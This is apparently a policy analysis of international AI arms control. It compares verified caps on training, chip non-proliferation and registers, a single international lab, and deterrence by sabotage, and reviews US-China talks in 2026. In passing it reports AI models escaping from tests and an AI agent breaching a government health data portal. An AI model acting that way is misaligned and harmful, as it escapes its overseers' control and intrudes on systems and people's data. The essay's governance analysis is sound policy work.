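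The claim is also hard to refute, because "substitute" can be applied so loosely. After a treaty has worked, historians can usually find some other weapon that its members relied on. Most of the people who signed the naval treaty did not see aircraft carriers as a substitute for battleships, though carriers look like one now.

Finke notes that the IAEA gained more control under the NPT than any international body had ever had by voluntary agreement, and attributes this to governments' deep fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in war at one in three or higher. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that AI has had no comparable shock, because incidents such as models escaping from tests have not yet done large-scale harm. Fear may not be enough, though, since the nuclear powers were also frightened and still accepted far less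 inspection than they asked of everyone else.

The superpowers' behaviour is better evidence that precedents can be broken. In 1963 the Soviet Union would not accept more than three inspections a year. In 1988, under Gorbachev, it let the United States station inspectors permanently outside one of its missile factories. Inspection technology improved in those 25 years, but Soviet policy changed much more.

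Negotiators could also try to provide the substitute that advanced AI is said to lack. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their existing models and build specialised ones. If those systems could do most of what armed forces want from AI, a cap on more powerful general models would resemble the INF Treaty, which removed one class of missile and left others that could reach the same targets. But a government that expects the next general model to decide a war will not accept an existing model as a substitute.

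## Can verifiable limits and non-proliferation be combined?

Even if the United States and China capped their training runs and let each other's inspectors check, a company in France or the United Arab Emirates could still build larger models and overtake them. Non-proliferation would help prevent this, but by itself it would not limit what the leading nations build. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that an eventual agreement may borrow from several of the regimes they compare.

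### How each depends on the other

Non-proliferation fails if the leading nations cannot keep advanced AI to themselves, and open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Without a cap on the leaders, governments would have to monitor data centres in many places. A cap would reduce this problem by stopping the leaders from training more advanced models that others could steal, copy or publish.

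Limits fail if outsiders can overtake the countries that accept them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. It is unclear how much further anyone would then have to go to reach superintelligence, but the American or Chinese government would have a strong reason to leave the agreement if it saw a third country about to overtake it.

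Outsiders could also steal an American model capable of AI research and use it in another country to continue the work that the treaty had stopped in America. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Scher's list of 28 measures to support limits on research therefore includes preventing the spread of such models and of the algorithms and data used to make them.

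Nuclear arms control also depended on non-proliferation. START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT supported this limit by keeping down the number of nuclear-armed countries that either side had to deter.

The end of New START shows how a gap in non-proliferation can weaken a limit. The NPT sets no ceiling on China's arsenal. Trump wanted a treaty that included China, and he let the limits on American and Russian warheads lapse. A cap on American and Chinese AI could end the same way if a third country built a large programme.

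### What the combination could be worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why combining limits with non-proliferation is attractive. In this example, ten developers are building the most advanced AI, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Non-proliferation would cut the number of developers to three, and limits would cut each developer's yearly chance to 0.2%. With *n* developers and a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ⁿ.

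| Policy | Developers | Yearly chance for each | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 2% | 87% |
| Non-proliferation alone | 3 | 2% | 45% |
| Limits alone, which all ten obey | 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Both | 3 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Limits on three leaders, with seven others unrestricted | 10 | 0.2% for three, 2% for seven | 77% |

In this example, limits reduce risk more than non-proliferation only because they are assumed, using invented numbers, to cut each developer's risk tenfold. They also have to cover every developer, because the risk barely falls if they bind only three leaders and the other seven developers carry on.

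Assuming that developers' risks are independent may overstate the benefit of non-proliferation. If all the developers used the same flawed method and failed together, the ten-year chance would be 18% whether there were ten of them or three, and only limits would reduce it. The risks are probably partly correlated, since developers make many of their own mistakes but also copy each other's methods.

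The model also assigns every developer the same annual risk, although a company at the frontier is probably more dangerous than one far behind it. It leaves out harm done by people using AI and the value of whatever AI the world would give up.

Above all, it assumes that neither measure affects the other. They might help each other, because inspectors can watch three developers more closely than ten, and three developers have fewer rivals to fear. But chip controls might also drive an excluded country to build advanced AI in secret. If two secret developers each ran a 2% yearly risk alongside the three capped ones, the ten-year chance would be 37% instead of 6%. Most of the combination's benefit therefore depends on whether excluded countries tolerate it.

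### One register for both

In a combined regime, the United States and China would keep their AI industries but accept caps on training and inspectors in Virginia and Guizhou. Other countries could buy advanced chips in quantity only if they showed where the chips were and how they were being used. No government would let its companies publish models above an agreed level of danger. In return, complying countries would get AI services and enough computing power for ordinary uses.

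Verifiable limits and non-proliferation would both rely on the same list of chips. When a chip left a factory in Taiwan, the maker would record its serial number and buyer, and later owners would keep the entry up to date. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, some analysts think such a list might be surprisingly feasible, and Google has patented a way to verify individual chips.

If 10,000 chips then disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia, they might have gone to a country not supposed to have them, which would be a failure of non-proliferation. Or they might be in an undeclared data centre in Guizhou, helping China exceed its cap. Inspectors would start from the same missing entries in either case.

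Smuggled chips are a problem for both American export controls and a future cap on China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 of these chips, connected in one data centre, could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Tracing them would help enforce today's export controls and build the inventory that a future cap would need.

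A register of chips would not show where models had gone, because a model can be copied without moving any chips. Governments would need separate rules on publication and on security inside AI companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could start now by agreeing on how to test whether open-weight models help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Neither government wants terrorists to have such help, so this agreement may be easier to negotiate than a cap.

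Countries could share the benefits in several ways. They could use pooled computing facilities instead of each paying for its own programme, as the draft proposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point to civil aviation and shipping, where countries that meet international standards gain access to foreign markets. Under a similar system for AI, a Brazilian company that met the standards could sell its services in the United States and China. But market access would give armed forces little reason to hold back, since they are not trying to sell anything.

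### The draft treaty's terms for outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes a combined regime in detail. Unlike the NPT, it sets the same cap for every member, including the United States and China, and its harshest terms apply only to countries that do not join.

| Item | Sales between members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of refusal |
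| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumption of refusal |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with permission |

The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Without the stricter rules, a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would be watching, but according to the draft, members could withdraw this access too.

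The draft's definition of an advanced chip covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country that stayed out would therefore need permission to import many modern electronics. This would be a strong reason to join, but the restrictions would be far broader than today's controls on AI chips.

Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. They think a similar arrangement could cover its chip factories.

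The draft also requires members to do more about outsiders than the NPT does. In the NPT, the nuclear powers promise not to help other countries get the bomb. Members of the AI treaty would promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence anywhere. These efforts would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Countries that had never joined, or had left, could still be targets. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the United States and China would review the action through the Executive Council.

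The most doubtful part of the draft is its legal case for using force against states that have not accepted the treaty. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The draft's answer is that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone and might come too quickly for a later response. But a government that does not share this view of the danger would regard an air strike as unprovoked.

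Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country, some of them reluctantly. That is plausible, since non-members could lose their supply of chips and risk being attacked. But a country that joined for those reasons might be more tempted to cheat than one that joined because it feared superintelligence.

### Controls first or limits first?

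It would be easier to start with chip controls, because the United States already has them and exporters' records could provide the first entries in a register of chips. But the current controls encourage Chinese companies to use smugglers and develop a chip industry that foreigners cannot monitor.

Successful controls could also make a cap harder to negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a concession big enough to persuade the United States to accept a cap if the controls had given it a large lead.

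If governments started with limits instead, the United States and China could show that they had given something up before they asked Brazil or the United Arab Emirates to do the same. But they would be relying on largely untested checks, and by the draft's estimate they would have only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

For nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came 23 years before the verifiable limits in START I. AI negotiators cannot count on that much time between the two steps, because better algorithms make chip controls less effective every year.

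Scher and colleagues propose a sequence that starts with sharing information. The United States and China would begin by declaring that neither would be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would also start tracking chips and disclose some of what they found. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and on the location and capacity of their data centres, while other countries began making voluntary declarations. The two governments would then negotiate the limits and test the checks on each other. In the fourth stage, the caps and the chip embargo on non-members would take effect together.

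The paper's appendix puts the largest groups of chips first, allowing one day to register a group of 10,000 H100s, ten days for 1,000 and 100 days for 100. Each deadline falls shortly before a group of that size could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty text sets a looser deadline of 120 days for every group, which is long enough for about 100 chips to complete a forbidden run before anyone registers them.

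A register is a sensible first step because it would be useful even if the negotiations later failed. American officials could use it to find smuggled chips, and Chinese officials could use it to keep chips from criminals. But a register would not make any AI system safer.

### The case against doing both

A combined regime would have to overcome two sets of opponents. Caps would cost AI developers money, and defence officials might also oppose them. Chip controls would cost chipmakers and their foreign customers money, and might meet resistance from diplomats. If a government insists on adopting both policies together, this opposition could prevent it from adopting either.

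In the invented numbers, non-proliferation alone leaves a 45% risk of catastrophe, and having neither measure leaves 87%. On these numbers, a government that could be sure of getting non-proliferation should risk getting neither by holding out for both only if its chance of success were at least slightly better than even. It can avoid this gamble by adopting one measure and keeping it in force while it negotiates the other.

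Each measure might also make the other easier to accept. American companies would have less reason to fight a cap if foreign companies could not use it to overtake them. Foreign governments would have less reason to resent chip controls if American companies were under limits too. No country has tried combining the two, so this benefit is untested.

Countries other than the United States and China might distrust the arrangement. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with only those two countries, which could amend the treaty for every member without anyone else's vote. Both would also have to approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, but Brazil, for example, could not. The draft removes the NPT's inequality over what states may build but leaves them with unequal power to refuse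 inspections.

Supporters can answer that the leading nations would at least face a cap that inspectors check, whereas the NPT only obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate. The Executive Council could also admit more members. Letting no country veto an inspection on its own territory would be fairer still, although Washington and Beijing might then refuse to sign. A council of two could look outdated fairly soon. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that international institutions often reflect the balance of power when they are created and provoke more disputes as it changes.

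Export controls may also undermine negotiations over limits. Chinese officials who think the United States is using chip controls to hold China back may suspect the same motive behind a proposed cap. One answer is to apply the controls only to countries outside the agreement. Under the draft, Chinese companies could normally buy American AI chips, including advanced ones the United States now withholds, if they installed them in inspected data centres, which would give American negotiators something valuable to offer.

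It would also give American critics a good argument, because China would have a large stock of the best chips if the agreement collapsed. The draft requires a departing country to hand over or disable its chip clusters, but a government that had decided to race could ignore this rule. The other members might then have to choose between accepting the loss and attacking the data centres.

### One laboratory for the world

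An International Monopoly would take both ideas further by leaving the most advanced AI to a single international body. In the invented example, one developer with a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe has an 18% chance of causing one within ten years. If having no rivals let it work slowly enough to cut the yearly risk to 0.2%, the ten-year chance would be 2%.

A monopoly might also need less intrusive inspection than a cap, because inspectors would only have to check whether any other large data centre existed, not what it was computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the body could control the supply of advanced chips, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have controlled uranium, and keep its training methods secret. Companies could still write code and analyse data elsewhere, as long as they could not build the most powerful systems without the body.

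The idea grew partly out of the physicist Niels Bohr's hopes for an "open world". Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union, because countries without secrets would have less reason to suspect each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think complete openness could be disastrous with AI if it let one person cause mass destruction. A monopoly would keep some of the international science Bohr wanted but leave the dangerous technology in one place.

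A joint project's monopoly on advanced AI might eventually need little enforcement, if the project could pull so far ahead that nobody else tried to compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and the European Union together might gain such a lead, even against other great powers. But a large lead does not help if a much weaker model is enough to design a biological weapon. The world would then need inspections outside the monopoly as well.

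The main weakness is that the body might misuse its power, or that one group of countries might take it over and deny everyone else the benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries in the Global South in particular to hesitate before trusting richer countries with that power. They suggest putting the body's data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them if the body became a threat. This might discourage a takeover, but it would also let one angry government destroy a project the whole world relied on.

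The United States and China would first have to give up their own most advanced projects, which is a larger concession than accepting a limit. They would give up less under a combined regime, because their companies could keep developing AI below the limit.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines non-proliferation with the threat of sabotage instead of agreed caps. Its version of non-proliferation is narrower than NPT+ because it is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track chips and protect models from theft, and companies would build in safeguards against misuse. The strategy also calls for countries to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, partly by making more chips at home.

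The threat of sabotage is meant to restrain the great powers. A country racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly dominate everyone else. Its rivals have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

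Rivals could begin by spying on the project, then quietly damage the training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer could not hide from these attacks. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies inside the project could still sabotage it.

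"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because governments would break a treaty without verification or the threat of force. This objection is fair against a pause based on promises, but weaker against a cap with inspectors and agreed penalties. The advantage of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that it could work without long negotiations, since states already have many of the means to sabotage each other's AI projects.

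The main weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that governments have not agreed on what would justify an attack. Each would decide for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous, and it might be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. But they also favour cyberattacks that leave few traces, and they note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage.

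Secrecy makes deterrence less reliable. Suppose American hackers ruin 10 out of 100 Chinese training runs, and a fifth of the other 90 fail because of ordinary faults. China would see 28 failures without knowing that 18 were accidents. It might retaliate for an accident, or mistake an American warning for one.

MAIM would also need some of the same agreements as a treaty. Its proponents want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows sabotage as a last resort, but it sets a cap in advance, so China would know which training runs risked an American attack and could avoid starting them.

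## Would the United States and China accept inspected limits?

Agreed limits would spare the United States and China the dangers of sabotage, but only if both governments preferred limits to racing. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in charge of major military decisions. They did not agree to cap AI development or let inspectors into each other's data centres.

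### How a lead changes the bargain

An equal cap takes more from whichever country is ahead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose winning the race is worth 100 points to a government, while losing it, or a catastrophe that ruins both countries, is worth 0. An equal cap leaves the two countries level and is worth 50 points to each.

Let *r* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the United States wins if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 100 × *p* × (1 − *r*) to the United States and 100 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) to China. Let *q* be the chance that the other side cheats on the cap and wins, which reduces the cap's value to 50 × (1 − *q*). Each government accepts the cap if it is worth at least as much as racing.

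| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Chance that the other side cheats and wins | American odds of winning at which both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Exactly 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 17% to 83% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% to 67% |
| 20% | 20% | Exactly 50% |
| 20% | 30% | None |

If racing is safe, the country that is ahead will refuse limits. If racing endangers both countries, they can agree even when one is ahead, though the chance of cheating makes agreement harder. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to negotiate before one country pulls far ahead. They add that some uncertainty about who will win may be necessary to get any governance started.

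Each government will act on its own estimate of its chances, and both estimates may be too high. Suppose the danger is 20%, and the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning while China thinks it has a 60% chance. The United States then wants at least 56 points and China at least 48, which together exceed the 100 available. Something like this may be happening. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

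If the two sides agreed on the odds, an unequal deal could satisfy the country that is ahead. If the danger is 20% and the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 64 points to the United States and 16 to China, so both would gain from a deal worth 70 to the United States and 30 to China. The Washington Naval Treaty was unequal too. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan resented the ratio and eventually left. For AI, an unequal deal might let American companies train larger models than Chinese ones, which would be hard for any Chinese leader to sign.

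The naval treaty is also a useful test of the claim in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) that two powers have only ever agreed on strategic arms when they were equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. Britain had the largest navy in the world in 1922 and accepted equality with the United States, largely because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans. The treaty had five members, so it does not quite fit a claim about two powers, but it supports the general point that a leading power may accept a cap if it expects to lose its lead anyway.

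Cheating is especially dangerous under an AI agreement because one successful violation might leave the victim too weak to retaliate. If the other side has a 2% chance each year of cheating and winning, the cumulative chance reaches 20% after 11 years. In the table, when the danger of racing is also 20%, that risk rules out an equal cap unless the rivals are perfectly matched.

### Does Washington want a two-year lead first?

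Some Americans instead want to close the gaps in export controls and extend the American lead before negotiating. They think China would then see that waiting could only bring a worse deal. Mahmood writes that "US policymakers" want to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement.

Mahmood names no policymaker and cites no document to support the claim. The closest public remark came from Trump on 26 September, when he described the lead he thought the United States already had. He told reporters, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," and added that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not make a longer lead a condition for talks, and his government had just agreed to hold some. The claim is therefore better evidence of what some American hawks want than of US policy.

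Trump's estimate is also rather high. Mahmood cites estimates of six to twelve months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

A weakness of the hawks' plan is that, in the model, a longer lead would make China more willing to sign but the United States less willing. Trump has already given the US lead as his reason for not cooperating more closely: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A government that refuses to open up with a one-year lead may not want to with a three-year lead either.

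### What the two governments have said

In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but on 20 November, back from Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out. Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

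VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. These statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules from international bodies but would consider a deal with Xi alone. That position would rule out an agency like the IAEA and would allow technology caps, which each country enforces on its own companies. But "guardrails" could also mean only a shared list of safety tests.

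American companies face few binding limits at home either. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. The companies promised internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits, meant to cover models during training as well as after release. Mahmood notes that the accord does not legally require any of this.

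The audits could still be useful practice for treaty inspections, because an auditor who follows a training run to look for biological or cyber risks sees much of what a treaty inspector would need to see. But China is not a party to the accord, so Chinese officials might not learn what the auditors found, and if they did, they would have to take the auditors' word for it.

Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's formal proposals are broader. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution for AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 China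 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Neither proposal caps the size of training runs or offers foreigners access to Chinese data centres.

Under the model, China should be keener than the United States on an equal cap. It makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, according to Mahmood, who also reports that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. Yet inspection could embarrass Beijing, since most of China's computing power, Mahmood says, comes from American chips that are smuggled or rented abroad. A full register of chips would show the US government which ones to cut off, so China would want an amnesty or an end to the export controls before declaring its chips.

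### The dialogue and the incident channel

Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month. The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and China's Foreign Ministry issued a one-page statement the next day.

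The two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a separate channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

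On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

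It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on it. If that meeting counts, the governments met their deadline, and the main result was the unwritten understanding on military decisions. But a conversation between presidents differs from specialists comparing safety tests or deciding when to send an alert.

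| Step | Does it limit AI development? | Does it let a rival inspect? | What does it oblige a leading state to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's proposals (2023 and 2025) | No | No | Nothing |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | No | Talk, and send warnings on terms still undefined |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No cap, only voluntary safety controls | No, only audits of American companies | Nothing |
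| Human control of military decisions (November 2026) | No, it concerns use | No | Keep a promise that nobody has written down |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Nothing so far |

The incident channel is the most likely of these to help with verification later. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. They would then have to agree on how severe an incident must be before they warn each other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. The channel would not reveal the size of a training run, but each government would have to collect information from its companies and decide what to show a rival.

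In a Cold War parallel, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1971 to warn each other about accidental or unauthorised nuclear incidents, and eight months later they signed the ABM Treaty. But they had been negotiating limits on weapons since 1969. The United States and China have no such negotiations under way, and McGuire thinks their modest results in September may be close to the most that their relationship allows.

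### Companies are easier to inspect than governments

As long as companies do most AI research, an outside body could monitor OpenAI without entering any US government laboratories. To reassure China, the body would have to be accountable to both China and the United States. An auditor chosen under the White House Accord would not qualify, but one that both governments appointed might.

Both governments are already becoming more involved in how AI models are released. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system in the United States, where officials use export controls to decide which models are available to the public, which only to approved users and which to nobody. China is moving towards a similar system, in which developers would have to keep their most capable models closed. Each government fears that the other will use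 such models to attack its networks.

This could both help and hurt the prospects for limits. Technology caps depend on governments controlling their own companies, and a government that can block a model's release is closer to being able to block a training run. But officials who see a model as a possible weapon will want to keep its training secret, including from foreign inspectors.

The two governments may also exempt their own work. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that national bans on biological and chemical weapons research sometimes let governments do such research to develop countermeasures. A similar exemption could make a cap on AI ineffective. If the armed forces kept 100,000 chips outside the inspected system, and each performed the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed in earlier examples, they could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

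For this reason Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that it would be dangerous to design a regime on the assumption that states will stay out of AI development. Starting with companies still makes sense, because inspectors could gain experience and the two governments could test each other's good faith. But the agreement would need a plan for military data centres from the start, since the governments will find those harder to give up later.

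Emery-Xu and colleagues also suspect that the United States and China would rather give each other a veto over a third party's training runs than over their own. If so, they may find it easier to agree on controlling other countries than on inspecting each other, and their first agreement could look more like non-proliferation than like limits.

### What could change their positions

A serious accident might change both governments' estimate of the danger, and in the model a leader's willingness to deal depends on that estimate. Earlier warnings include the attack on Hugging Face. Australia also said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. These events may have helped produce the incident channel and the talk of guardrails, but they have not produced a limit.

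The kind of incident also matters. Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An accident in American AI research that shut down Chinese hospitals would show both governments that they shared a problem, while a deliberate attack would more likely convince the victim that it needed stronger AI of its own. Bessent already cites cyberattacks using Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead, Reuters reported.

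American voters have become more sceptical of the industry. According to KJZZ, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres in the 3 November elections. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But many of the complaints about data centres concern noise and pollution, which quieter and cleaner buildings would fix. Trump responded by telling communities to make the developers pay.

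Congress could not easily impose an agreement on an unwilling president. It would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass national limits over his veto, and only the president can negotiate a treaty, which two-thirds of senators must then approve. The elections may even have made a deal harder. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. Trump also has only two years left in office, so Xi has reason to doubt that an unwritten understanding will last beyond then.

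Better verification would lower the chance that a cheater wins. In the table, when the danger is 40%, cutting that chance from 20% to zero widens the range of odds at which both sides accept limits from 33–67% to 17–83%. Better verification would also answer critics who say that China would cheat. But Trump's stated objection is that the United States would give up its lead, and perfect inspections would not change that. They might strengthen the objection, because a cap that nobody could evade would remove the lead more reliably.

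Pressure from abroad has had little effect on either government so far. China has the most leverage over the United States, because American industry needs Chinese rare earths and American data centres use many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Beijing has used this leverage to resist tariffs and chip controls, not to demand limits on AI. Smaller countries can get the two countries to compete to supply them. When the Chinese technology company Huawei bid to build data centres for Egypt, American officials hurried to prepare a counteroffer. Such competition gets Egypt a better price but gives neither supplier a reason to build less.

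The American lead could also shrink. If Chinese companies caught up, the United States would give up much less by accepting an equal cap, and Trump's main objection would disappear. His government might still tighten chip controls and try to pull ahead again, as it did in November. It would be more likely to consider a cap if that failed, much as Britain accepted a smaller navy only when it could no longer afford to build a larger one.
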